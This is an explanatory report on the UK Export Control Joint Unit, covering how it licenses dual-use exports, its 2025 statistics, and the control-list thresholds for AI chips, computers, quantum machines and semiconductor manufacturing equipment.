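# The UK Export Control Joint Unit and controls on semiconductors and AI-relevant technology

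## The unit, the law and how a licence is decided

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) is the part of the British government that licenses exports of military goods and of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A company has to apply to it to sell missiles abroad, and also to sell certain machine tools, lasers or chemicals. The British control lists also include some computers, some advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment. Most applicants get their licence. In 2025 ECJU refused 3.6% of the standard applications it settled.

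In the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), ministers say export controls are meant to restrict access to sensitive technology so that British exports do not contribute to weapons of mass destruction programmes, destabilising build-ups of conventional arms, internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war. The danger is harder to judge from the object itself with a chip than with a rifle, because the same chip can run a hospital scanner or a weapons simulation. Much of the work therefore goes into finding out who the buyer is and who might get the goods next.

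### From 2016 to the 2026 department

Until the summer of 2016, the officials who worked on export licences sat in separate departments. The government's 2015 security and defence review set out plans for seven joint units across government, including one for export controls, to remove duplication and pool expertise, according to *Reforms in the UK Export Control Organisation (ECO)* (2015), a briefing by the law firm Dechert.

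ECJU began work on 18 July 2016. According to the official notice, as reported in International Trade Compliance Update's *UK Export Control Joint Unit goes live* (2016), the unit brought the existing Export Control Organisation into one building with the licensing staff of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The newly formed Department for International Trade hosted the unit, and its Secretary of State took over the decision on each licence. Exporters would have noticed little change, since they kept the same process and online system.

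That department lasted less than seven years. In February 2023, the government merged it with parts of the old business department to form the Department for Business and Trade, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business and Trade 2022-23*.

In the latest change, in July 2026, the Department for Business and Trade was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) as part of a new prime minister's reshuffle (UK Government, *Machinery of Government changes*, 22 July 2026). The UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) named Jonathan Reynolds as its Secretary of State on 20 July, and he was sworn in the next day (Privy Council, 2026). The government announced the wider reorganisation on 21 July (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026).

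So far, the reorganisation seems to have changed little for ECJU except the name of its parent department. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), from October, still has the old department in its postal address. The changes around the unit may matter more. BIST also took in the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers on national security grounds, so one Secretary of State is now responsible for controls on both the sale of a British chipmaking tool to a foreign buyer and the sale of the company that makes it. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, so the government's own specialists on advanced AI answer to a different minister.

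### The legal layers

The Export Control Act 2002 gives ministers the power to control exports. Section 9 is the basis for the guidance officials follow when they judge licence applications, and section 10 is the basis for the annual report to Parliament.

Much of the detail is in the Export Control Order 2008, which ministers made under the Act. Schedule 2 is the UK military list, and Schedule 4 groups countries by the sanctions and embargoes on them, so it changes as sanctions change.

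The more important text for chips is Council Regulation 428/2009, an EU regulation that Britain kept as "assimilated" law after leaving the EU. Annex I is the main dual-use list, and each entry has a number and a set of technical limits. The list comes largely from international regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose participating states agree common lists of arms and dual-use technology.

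Unlike exporters in Great Britain, those in Northern Ireland follow the EU's current dual-use rules, Regulation 2021/821, under the Windsor Framework, the agreement with the EU on Northern Ireland's trade. The British and EU control lists have a common origin but are amended separately. In 2025, ministers in London amended the British framework with two sets of regulations, and the European Commission amended the list for Northern Ireland with its own regulation in September. A firm with sites in Belfast and Bristol therefore has to check both lists for the same product.

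The latest amendments to UK export control law, the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026, change both the 2008 Order and the assimilated regulation. Ministers laid them before Parliament on 3 November, and they are due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated text of *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), as copied on the compliance website Mr. Sanctions. ECJU had told exporters in October to expect changes on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing technologies and specialised materials.

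An item on none of these lists may still need a licence because of its end use. Since 27 April 2026, the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation has licensed sanctioned goods that export controls do not otherwise cover (Global Sanctions, *UK issues notice to exporters on exports to sanctioned destinations*, 2026). ECJU still licenses controlled goods, even when the destination is under sanctions.

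### One application, step by step

Suppose a British firm wants to sell a factory in Asia a wafer-etching machine that is on the dual-use list. The firm applies for a standard individual export licence (SIEL), which covers named goods for a named recipient.

The firm applies online through SPIRE or its replacement, LITE. It must state who will use the machine and what for, and supply technical specifications detailed enough for ECJU's experts to tell whether the machine is on the control lists.

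Trade department officials triage the application. A Technical Assessment Unit checks the "rating", the control entry that covers the goods, and a Licensing Intelligence Team makes additional checks. The rating settles many cases. In 2025, ECJU told exporters that their goods needed no licence in 2,865 SIEL applications, about 19% of those closed. If something is missing, officials send the exporter a request for information and can stop the case if they get no answer. Exporters withdrew, or ECJU stopped, another 1,226 applications that year.

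The Licensing Unit then reviews the file and consults the advisory departments. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office considers sanctions, human rights, regional conflict and the situation in the destination, and may ask embassies or draw on press and charity reports. The Ministry of Defence considers the military and technical questions of whether an enemy could use the goods against British or allied forces and how the sale would affect capabilities that the forces want to protect. The two departments jointly lead on the risk that the goods end up with someone other than the intended recipient. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority for information security, advises on applications involving sensitive communications or computer technology. The energy department deals with chemical and nuclear questions.

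If an adviser recommends refusal, the trade department meets the advisory departments before anything goes out. The decision belongs to the Secretary of State at the trade department, now BIST. The views of the other departments are advice. (The Defence Secretary does decide on one related matter, the release of classified material to foreign buyers, through a procedure called Form 680.)

A refused exporter can appeal. A senior official who had no part in the original decision reviews the whole case, including any new information. The UK Government reported finalising 91 appeals in 2025, with a median time of 36 days, down from 106 days the year before. Only four succeeded, which could reflect sound first decisions or reviewers' reluctance to overturn colleagues.

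### The Criteria

Advisers and ministers work from the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria (the Criteria), which the government set out in a statement to Parliament on 8 December 2021. In order, they concern:

1. the UK's international obligations, including sanctions and non-proliferation treaties
2. human rights and humanitarian law in the destination
3. internal peace and security there
4. peace and security more widely
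5. the national security of the UK and its allies
6. the buyer country's conduct, including its attitude to terrorism
7. the risk of diversion
8. whether the purchase would seriously harm the recipient country's economy or development

Some of the Criteria bind ministers more tightly than others. Under Criteria 1 to 4, and part of 6, the government "will not grant a licence" in certain conditions, usually when it finds a "clear risk" of some stated harm. Criteria 5, 7 and 8 instead set out what the government "will take into account", and leave the weight to its judgement. Criteria 5 and 7 are the natural grounds for concern about a chip or a chipmaking tool, so exporters of these goods cannot easily predict whether they will get a licence.

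Criterion 5 covers the risk that the items would damage the security of the UK, its territories or its allies, the risk that they would be used against those countries' forces, and the need to protect classified information and capabilities. The first risk is broad and could include a sale that strengthens a rival's military industry over years, even if no weapon is involved.

Criterion 7 is about diversion, which means an export passing to a user or use other than the one declared, but its wording also covers undesirable use by the stated buyer. Officials consider whether the recipient country has effective export controls, whether it has the technical ability to use the items, and how likely re-export to an undesirable destination is. They also consider "reverse engineering or unintended technology transfer". For the etching machine in the example, that last factor may be the hardest, because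 engineers at a genuine declared factory can still take the machine apart.

The 2021 statement replaced the Consolidated EU and National Arms Export Licensing Criteria of March 2014, and its title omits the word "arms". The text refers to "items" and contains no separate tests for dual-use goods, so the same eight criteria apply to a processor as to an armoured vehicle. In exceptional circumstances, ministers may also refuse a licence on other grounds if the items could do significant harm to the UK's international relations.

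Diversion dominates the refusals. The table covers SIELs and the equivalent licences for brokers who arrange sales between two foreign countries.

| Ground for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 7: diversion | 321 | 486 | 437 |
| Unlisted goods: military end use | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| Criterion 5: national security | 175 | 180 | 113 |
| Criterion 1: arms embargoes | 39 | 53 | 74 |
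| Criterion 4: peace and security | 3 | 6 | 45 |
| Criterion 2: repression, humanitarian law | 22 | 39 | 35 |
| Unlisted goods: weapons of mass destruction | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| All other grounds | 15 | 18 | 7 |

A refusal often rests on several grounds, so the 2025 column adds up to far more than that year's 508 refusals. Criterion 7 was a ground in 437 of them. The count is by ground, not technology, so it does not show how many refusals concerned semiconductors.

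### Which licence fits

A standard individual export licence (SIEL) suits a single sale, or a buyer whom officials want to examine closely. It normally lasts two years, or until the exporter has shipped the stated quantity. For a temporary export, such as goods sent for a demonstration, it lasts one year and the goods have to come back.

An open individual export licence (OIEL) suits a manufacturer that repeatedly ships the same sort of goods to the same countries. It generally lasts five years, and the applicant may not have to give quantities or name every end user before ECJU issues it. ECJU turns some applicants away because of this flexibility, and in 2025 it rejected 44 OIEL applications and granted 247. Exporters cannot appeal a rejection, because they can still apply for SIELs for the same goods.

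An open general export licence (OGEL) needs no individual application. ECJU publishes the licence with its list of goods, destinations and conditions, and any exporter who meets the terms can register online and start shipping. ECJU assesses the whole class of exports once and inspects users' records later. Exporters made 1,192 OGEL registrations in 2025. ECJU expects a new Dual-Use OGEL to save them more than 500 individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026).

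OIELs became less flexible in 2026. In March, *NTE 2026/09* (2026), from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), limited the changes that a holder can make to an existing OIEL to a short list, such as a new company address or a new recipient in a country that the licence already covers. From 1 December, ECJU stopped issuing the special OIELs for cryptographic goods. Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026) explains that firms exporting goods or technology with cryptographic functions must now apply for a military or a dual-use OIEL, depending on the item. Licences already in force stay valid. Applicants will describe and explain categories of goods, such as "information security equipment" that includes routers and access points, instead of listing individual items. This change affects makers of network hardware most directly.

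### The 2025 figures, and why decisions ran late

ECJU received 14,849 SIEL applications in 2025. It issued 10,414 licences and refused 501 applications. The UK Government's *Note of corrections* to the official statistics gives 10,416 licences issued, and the difference may be the two transhipment licences that the annual report counts separately. The same note raises the total value of licences in the 2025 country statistics by 43%, from £9.7 billion to £13.9 billion, to correct a processing error. ECJU has labelled its figures "official statistics in development" since December 2024, and the size of this correction suggests that the label is appropriate.

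On speed, ECJU aims to finish 70% of SIEL cases within 20 working days and 99% within 60. It missed both targets in 2025.

| System, 2025 | Within 20 working days | Within 60 working days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | 51% | 72% | 20 days |
| LITE | 53% | 91% | 19 days |

The two rows are not quite comparable because SPIRE measures time from when the exporter submits the application, while LITE measures it from the most recent amendment. Both exclude days spent waiting for the exporter to answer questions. A firm that amends its LITE application late in the process can therefore wait much longer than 20 working days for a decision that still counts as on time.

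One of the two explanations ministers offer is the change of computer system from SPIRE to LITE. LITE opened to a wide trial in September 2024, and in 2025 it handled 87% of SIELs. Staff had to learn it, fix faults that appeared only at scale, advise the developers and keep SPIRE running while processing licences. The worst results against the 20-day target came early in the year. SPIRE's figures were also worse because the routine applications went to LITE.

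Their other explanation is that cases have become harder. The UK Government reported that the number of applications stayed fairly steady, but more of them needed detailed review by several departments. It attributed this to Russia sanctions, support for Ukraine, conflict in the Middle East and closer checks on emerging and dual-use technologies. Those technologies include advanced chips and related equipment, so their exporters have reason to expect the slower, more detailed review.

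Ministers have not published how much each of the two causes contributed. Since the 60-day target began in 2013, ECJU has met it only in 2014 and 2016, both long before the migration, which suggests that the software is not the only cause. The unit has since started to assess similar complex applications in batches, shortened the procedure for simple refusals and begun piloting an automated triage tool in one advisory team.

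The UK Government's *Strategic export controls commentary* for January to March 2026 shows some signs of recovery. The share of LITE cases closed within 20 working days rose from 63% in the previous quarter to 66%, but the share for SPIRE fell from 58% to 55%.

### Scrutiny in Parliament

For years the House of Commons scrutinised arms exports through the Committees on Arms Export Controls, made up of members of several select committees. The Commons has since abolished them, and the Business and Trade Committee has taken over the work, with a Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls. According to the UK Parliament, the Business and Trade Committee has been examining how the licensing system operates and whether Parliament has enough information to hold ministers to account. The UK Parliament's *Export controls* (2026) records that ministers from the trade, foreign and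 defence departments gave evidence together on 15 July 2026. The Commons ordered the annual report to be printed the same day, less than a week before the reshuffle.

The quarterly licensing statistics reach Parliament about four and a half months after the period they cover. They record what ECJU approved, at the value the exporter expected when applying. Exporters may ship much less than that, or nothing. ECJU does not yet publish figures on how far exporters use their licences, but it is working on a system for this with HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces the controls at the border.

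## Which chips, computers and chipmaking tools are listed

A firm that wants to know whether its product needs a licence looks first for a control entry that covers it, such as 3B001. The first digit is the category, from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). Electronics are in Category 3 and computers in Category 4. The letter is the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means the information needed to develop, make or use something. So 3B001 covers machines for making chips.

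The last three digits of an entry's code show where the entry came from. In the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), 3A001 has a margin mark for the Wassenaar Arrangement, 3A101 has one for the Missile Technology Control Regime and 3A201 has one for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The entry for advanced chips, 3A501, has no mark because it comes from none of these regimes.

Whether an entry covers an item can depend on a few words. Some entries require a machine to have "all of the following" features, so a machine that lacks one of them is not covered by that entry.

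### Why some entries bypass Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. It works by consensus, so any member can block a change to the common lists. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have still needed its agreement to change the lists, even though it is the country many of them most want to keep military technology from.

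The members still agree on routine changes, such as the December 2023 updates that Britain put into law the next spring. Some of these loosened controls. Signal analysers, which measure radio signals, used to be controlled on frequency alone above 90 gigahertz, and that threshold is now 110 gigahertz.

According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the UK and "a number of like-minded countries" committed to introducing new controls on advanced chips and quantum computers, each in its own law. The memorandum gives national security as the reason for the controls and does not mention Russia, but the Russian veto is the most likely reason the countries chose to use their own laws.

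### From PL9013 to the 500 series

*The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, which took effect on 1 April 2024, added three entries to the national list in Schedule 3 of the 2008 Order: PL9013 for electronics, PL9014 for computers, and PL9015 for materials processing, mainly metal 3D printers. The entries applied to sales to every destination, including both Canada and China.

Ministers held no formal consultation. The Department for Business and Trade argued that one was not appropriate because the threat was serious and no other policy would achieve the same result. It judged the regulatory impact on business to be low, though higher for a small number of quantum companies, and prepared no full impact assessment. The low estimate is plausible for AI chips, since Britain manufactures hardly any. The case against consulting looks weaker, because ministers changed the technical limits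 of the chip entry within 14 months, and chip firms could have commented on that sort of detail.

Those changes took effect on 20 May 2025, and ECJU called them "administrative" in a notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/13* (2025). By the end of that year, the chip entry no longer included a condition on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The condition was probably removed in May. If so, "administrative" was an understatement, because the removal brought at least one important Nvidia chip onto the list.

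On 16 December 2025, ministers deleted the three PL entries and moved their contents into Annex I, the main dual-use list, as 500-series entries. The EU's amended list had taken effect in Northern Ireland a month earlier, and the government wanted to "avoid regulatory divergence" within the UK, in the words of an official memorandum that Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* quotes. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) matches old numbers to new ones. It also lists six additions:

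- equipment for growing layers of silicon or silicon-germanium (3B501.a.4)
- lithography equipment (3B501.f)
- pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off masks in extreme ultraviolet lithography (3B501.m)
- deposition equipment (3B501.n)
- circuit boards with large programmable chips (3A502.i)
- certain metal alloy powders (1C513)

The latest list changes are in the 2026 regulations, which are due to take effect on 1 December. In its notice, as copied by Mr. Sanctions, ECJU attributes the changes partly to the 2025 reviews of the international regimes and partly to the UK's "wider international commitments", which suggests more texts agreed outside Wassenaar. The notice gives no entry numbers or technical limits, so anyone shipping after 1 December has to check the limits in the December 2025 list, including the one for AI chips, against the amended Annex I.

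The 2026 regulations also revoke a general authorisation, GEA001, in Great Britain. The new Dual-Use OGEL replaces it, but exporters registered for GEA001 on 1 December can use it until 1 April 2027.

### The advanced-chip test

The test for AI chips depends on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length matters because most chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that runs at 400 TOPS on 16-bit numbers and 800 TOPS on 8-bit numbers scores 6,400 either way.

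The 2024 regulations contain a worked example, a chip with two processors that each perform 200 TOPS at 16 bits:

2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

That is above the limit of 6,000. In 2024, however, the control covered a chip only if it also had a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, added up over all its inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. The control included this condition because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections make a chip less useful. But a manufacturer could avoid the control by slowing the connections without changing the processor.

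The December 2025 entry, 3A501.a.16, requires only a TPP of 6,000 or more. It also has a new formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count this as two operations, so an exporter can normally use the data sheet's speed without doubling it. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The speed must be for dense calculations. Chipmakers often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

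The new wording is narrower than the old in two respects. The 2024 text covered analogue processors, while 3A501.a.16 requires at least one digital processing unit. The 2024 text also used the longest bit length of any input or output, while the new text uses only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. This could matter for Nvidia's A100, which can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Its 312 TOPS give a TPP of 9,984 on a literal reading of the old text and 4,992 under the new one. Officials may never have read the 2024 wording so literally.

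The official example for the new formula seems to contain a mistake. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* states that a chip can reach 6,000 with 750 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits, but 300 times 16 is only 4,800. The correct 16-bit figure would be 375 TOPS. Because 4,800 is also an American threshold, the drafters may have adapted an American example and changed only half of it. An exporter who relied on the 16-bit figure would wrongly conclude that the A100 is listed.

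### Five chips against the British and American thresholds

The American entry for these chips, 3A090, also uses TPP. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, set the entry's main threshold at 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre.

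The table applies these tests to five chips, using the manufacturers' dense figures. For the H20, the figures are the specifications reported when Nvidia was offering it to Chinese customers. The link column gives the speed of the chip's main connection to other chips, in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Peak speed | TPP | Link | UK test, April 2024 | UK test, December 2025 | US threshold of 4,800 |
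|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 1,979 TOPS at 8 bits | 15,832 | 900 | Listed | Listed | Above |
| Nvidia H800 (SXM) | 1,979 TOPS at 8 bits | 15,832 | 400 | Not listed | Listed | Above |
| Graphcore Bow | 350 TOPS at 16 bits | 5,600 | 320 | Not listed | Not listed | Above |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 TOPS at 16 bits | 4,992 | 600 | Not listed | Not listed | Above |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 TOPS at 8 bits | 2,368 | 900 | Not listed | Not listed | Below |

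The H800 is an H100 with a slower link. Nvidia made it for China after the United States issued its first chip rules in October 2022. Those rules had a 600-gigabyte condition, which BIS dropped in October 2023. Britain adopted a similar condition six months later and kept it for at least a year, so during that time the British list did not cover the H800, which the United States had already moved to control.

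The remaining gap is the range from 4,800 to 6,000 TPP. It includes the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, and the Bow, designed by the Bristol company Graphcore. A British firm does not need a licence under the chip entry to export either, although an end-use control may still apply, and American law may apply to the Nvidia chip abroad. The gap has some practical importance because a little over three A100s have the TPP of one H100, so a buyer who can afford the extra chips and electricity can make up much of the difference.

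The H20 is below both thresholds. Its performance density is about 2.9, and its TPP is just under 2,400, where a lower American tier starts. Nvidia evidently designed it around the American limits. But TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20's memory supplies data at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) described the British entry as aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training", so the omission of memory speed is consistent with the entry's purpose. That purpose may be too narrow, because running models also takes a great deal of computing power.

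The American entry lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors, separately as 3A090.c. The British 500-series entries for electronics had no equivalent in December 2025.

American rules now also set a threshold for whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The British chip entry adds up TPP only within a single integrated circuit.

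### Computers, circuit boards and quantum machines

Most AI chips cross borders inside other products, so entry 4A507 (formerly PL9014.a.2) covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a listed chip. Under the 2024 wording, a single listed chip is enough for the entry to apply.

Because the rule tests each chip separately, it can cover a gaming computer but not a server with a much higher combined TPP. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, performs 838 TOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 6,704, so a gaming computer with one of these cards is listed under the December 2025 figures. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of 39,936 but is outside 4A507 because no single chip reaches 6,000. An older Wassenaar entry for fast computers, 4A003, may still cover the server, since it measures the whole machine's performance at higher precision.

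The 2024 regulations also controlled technology for the "use" of computers with listed chips. The definition of "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, so an exporter could need a licence for a technical manual as well as for the machine.

For boards with programmable chips, whose internal logic the customer can rearrange, 3A502.i instead sets a threshold of 1,800,000 total inputs to the small lookup tables that make up the logic. The list gives the example of a board with two chips, each with 150,000 six-input tables, which reaches the threshold exactly.

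Entry 4A506 controls quantum computers based on their error rate and number of working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). In the 2024 text, control starts at 34 working qubits if the average error in a standard two-qubit operation is no more than 1 in 10,000. The error limit rises with the number of qubits, and from 2,000 qubits the entry applies whatever the error rate. Annealing machines, a more specialised type, are exempt. Separate entries cover supporting equipment such as very low-temperature refrigerators and chips designed to work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder.

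### Chipmaking tools

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The Wassenaar entry, 3B001.f, covers a machine for this if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list gives a formula for the second limb:

minimum feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips, use light of 13.5 nanometres and so qualify on wavelength. The best machines of the previous generation use 193-nanometre light, with water between the lens and the wafer, and have a numerical aperture of 1.35:

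0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

These lithography machines therefore fall outside the Wassenaar entry on both counts. Chipmakers can still use them to make quite advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. The new lithography entry, 3B501.f, is probably meant to cover them, since the American and Dutch governments had already controlled the better ones in 2023.

Several other tool entries are easier to understand with some knowledge of gate-all-around transistors, a newer design. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel, and in this design the gate surrounds the channel, which gives better control at very small sizes. To make one common version, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon for the channel. Entry 3B501.a.4 covers equipment for growing the layers. In the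 2024 text, 3B501.k covers etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

The same entry covers some machines that etch in one direction, such as straight down. To be covered by this part of the entry, a machine must have pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Britain has manufacturers of etching and deposition equipment, including SPTS Technologies in Newport and Oxford Instruments near Bristol, so the tool entries may matter more to British industry than the chip entry.

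Entry 3B503 covers scanning electron microscopes that can photograph a chip with enough detail and positional accuracy for someone to recover its design and copy it. A microscope is covered only if it meets seven technical conditions. The 2024 text exempts microscopes built to accept standard wafer carriers, which excludes many of the inspection tools in ordinary chip factories. Entry 3D507 covers software that turns the images back into a circuit layout.

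### Know-how for gate-all-around chips

Entry 3E505 controls technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The 2024 text expressly includes process recipes, which are the settings for a particular manufacturing step. It leaves out information needed to maintain a tool or check that it works properly.

It also exempts process design kits, the software tools that a chip manufacturer supplies to designers so that their designs follow the rules of its production process. Design firms share these kits between offices and with partners, and without the exemption they could need a licence to send one abroad.

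It is less clear whether the finished design is controlled. The exemption covers only the kit, and the list's definition of "development" includes design data and layouts. A British designer who sends the layout of a gate-all-around chip to a factory in Taiwan therefore has to consider whether the layout is controlled technology. The general rule controls only the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled characteristics. The designer could reasonably argue that the gate-all-around structure comes from the factory's process, not the layout, but the entry's wording does not settle the point.

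## Unlisted goods, software and knowledge, and how the rules are enforced

An export can need a licence even if no control entry covers it. The Nvidia A100, for instance, is below the British threshold for AI chips, but ECJU can still require a licence if the buyer is a Chinese military laboratory. It can do this under end-use controls, which apply to unlisted items because of who will use them or for what purpose. One control concerns weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and the other is the Military End-Use Control (MEUC), which ministers widened in May 2022.

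### What an exporter has to know

The controls differ most in how much the exporter must know before they apply.

| Control | Use that causes concern | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| WMD | Any part of a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, or of the missiles to deliver them | The exporter knows or suspects it, or the government informs the exporter |
| MEUC, older form | Building, producing or maintaining military equipment in an embargoed destination | The exporter is aware of it, or ECJU informs the exporter in writing |
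| MEUC, illegal exports | Parts for military equipment that someone exported without permission | The exporter is aware of it, or ECJU informs the exporter |
| MEUC, since May 2022 | Any use by the military, police, security or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, or by those working for them | ECJU informs the exporter in writing |

The WMD control is the strictest because, according to the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, an exporter who merely suspects a WMD-related use must notify ECJU. The control also covers technical assistance, such as repairs or testing, and applies to British people anywhere in the world. Reasons for suspicion include a customer turning down routine installation or ordering equipment more powerful than the stated purpose requires.

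The 2022 form of the MEUC covers many more uses but places a lighter duty on the exporter. If a British company knows that a Chinese military institute wants its unlisted microscope for general research, the company has no duty under this part of the control to apply for a licence until ECJU writes to it. The UK government's *Military end-use controls*, updated in May 2026, only advises such a company to consult ECJU and consider applying.

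When ministers announced the change in December 2021, they said the wider control would apply only if the government informed the exporter (WorldECR, 2021). ECJU therefore cannot stop a sale until it finds out about it. It usually finds out when the exporter applies for a licence or when customs officers stop a shipment and ask for advice. Once ECJU has informed an exporter, the exporter still needs a licence even if it withdraws its application.

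The UK added China, Hong Kong and Macao to its embargoed destinations on 19 May 2022, the day the wider control took effect. The UK government's *NTE 2022/17* (2022) explained that this applied the MEUC to Chinese buyers but did not extend the partial arms embargo on China. There were 17 embargoed destinations by May 2026, including Russia, Iran and Myanmar.

Semiconductor design and manufacturing equipment is among the items that ECJU most often brings under the wider control, which can cover tools that narrowly miss the control list. For example, an etching machine with 19 separately controlled temperature elements is outside the part of entry 3B501.k that requires 20, but ECJU can still require a licence if the buyer works for China's armed forces.

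ECJU can use the 2022 control only if the export could have a "relevant consequence", such as a threat to national security or a breach of human rights. Medical goods for civilians are exempt, and so are consumer goods that are generally available to the public. The consumer exemption may make AI hardware harder to control. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, which is above the A100's but below the British limit of 6,000. Shops can sell it to anyone, so the exemption may cover it even if the buyer is a military laboratory.

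### Refusals, warnings and the 2025 review

ECJU cited the wider MEUC as a ground for 447 refusals in 2023, 296 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, a fall of 253 over the period. The UK Government counts refusals under the older form together with those under arms embargoes, and this combined figure rose from 39 to 74. Even if the older form accounted for that whole increase, it would offset only 35 of the 253.

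Ministers have not explained the fall, but warnings from ECJU's End-User Advisory Service may partly explain it. An exporter can submit the name of a foreign organisation, and ECJU replies if it has WMD or military concerns about that organisation. In 2025 ECJU completed 9,827 enquiries and sent 1,085 letters of concern, a fifth more than the 905 sent in 2024 but fewer than the 1,358 sent in 2023. MEUC refusals fell by a third in 2025. Some exporters may be dropping customers after a warning instead of applying and being refused. If so, the control prevents more sales than the refusal figures show.

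A letter of concern is advice about the buyer, not the item, and does not by itself create a licence requirement. But an exporter that has received one would find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of a military use.

In April 2024, the minister Alan Mak told the UK Parliament that the government hoped shortly to publish a review of export controls on emerging technologies and to consult the public. Officials merged that work with a review of the MEUC and finished both in the summer of 2025. The annual report gives only "some of the conclusions", which the National Security Council agreed:

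- The export control system is "agile and effective" at managing the risks of emerging technologies.
- Departments need to work more closely together, and with other countries, when they assess those technologies.
- Exporters most affected by the MEUC need more contact with officials and better guidance.

The third conclusion has had visible results, including meetings with businesses and research organisations. The first is hard to test without the evidence behind it. ECJU also led the reviews, so it was partly judging its own work.

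### Three transfers without a shipment

An intangible transfer means sending controlled software or technology electronically or by other non-physical means. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, bases its rules on where the sender and recipient are, regardless of where the servers are.

**Emailing a chip design.** Suppose a designer in Bristol emails a manufacturer in Taiwan the layout of an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000, which is on the control list. Stephenson Harwood's *UK export control regime* (2024) notes that, since April 2024, exporters have also needed a licence to transfer the technology for developing or producing such chips. The designer therefore needs a licence if the file, encrypted or not, contains information specific to the features that put the chip on the list. If the recipient is working from Shanghai that week, the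 destination is China, so the designer has to find out where the recipient is before sending the email. Reading the relevant part of the document over the telephone, or showing it on a shared screen, also counts as a transfer.

**Giving a colleague abroad access to a server.** The designer can store the same file on a server in Iceland without a licence if only people in Britain can open it. If a colleague in India will be able to open it, the firm needs a licence for India and should get it before granting access. The rule also applies to a British employee who opens the file on a business trip abroad, even if nobody else sees it. A cloud provider's foreign maintenance staff do not count as intended recipients if the firm has protected the file properly, for example with encryption. The owner of the technology remains responsible even if it pays another company to manage access.

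**Publishing research.** Controls do not apply to information in the public domain, or to basic scientific research with no specific practical aim. A published paper therefore needs no licence. But a researcher who sends a draft containing controlled technology to a foreign journal for peer review needs one, according to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, because the information is not yet public. The requirement ends on publication, which is odd because publication makes the technology available to everyone, while peer review may show it to only a few people abroad.

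Much doctoral work on chips falls outside the exemption for basic research because it is aimed at solving a specific technical problem, such as reducing heat or improving a manufacturing step. Even basic research can come under an end-use control if there are concerns about the recipient.

### Model weights and rented computing power

The government's guidance on technology predates the commercial spread of large language models. It does not mention model weights (the numbers set during training) or the rental of computing power. Whether and how the controls apply to either therefore depends on the general rules, which ECJU or a court could interpret differently.

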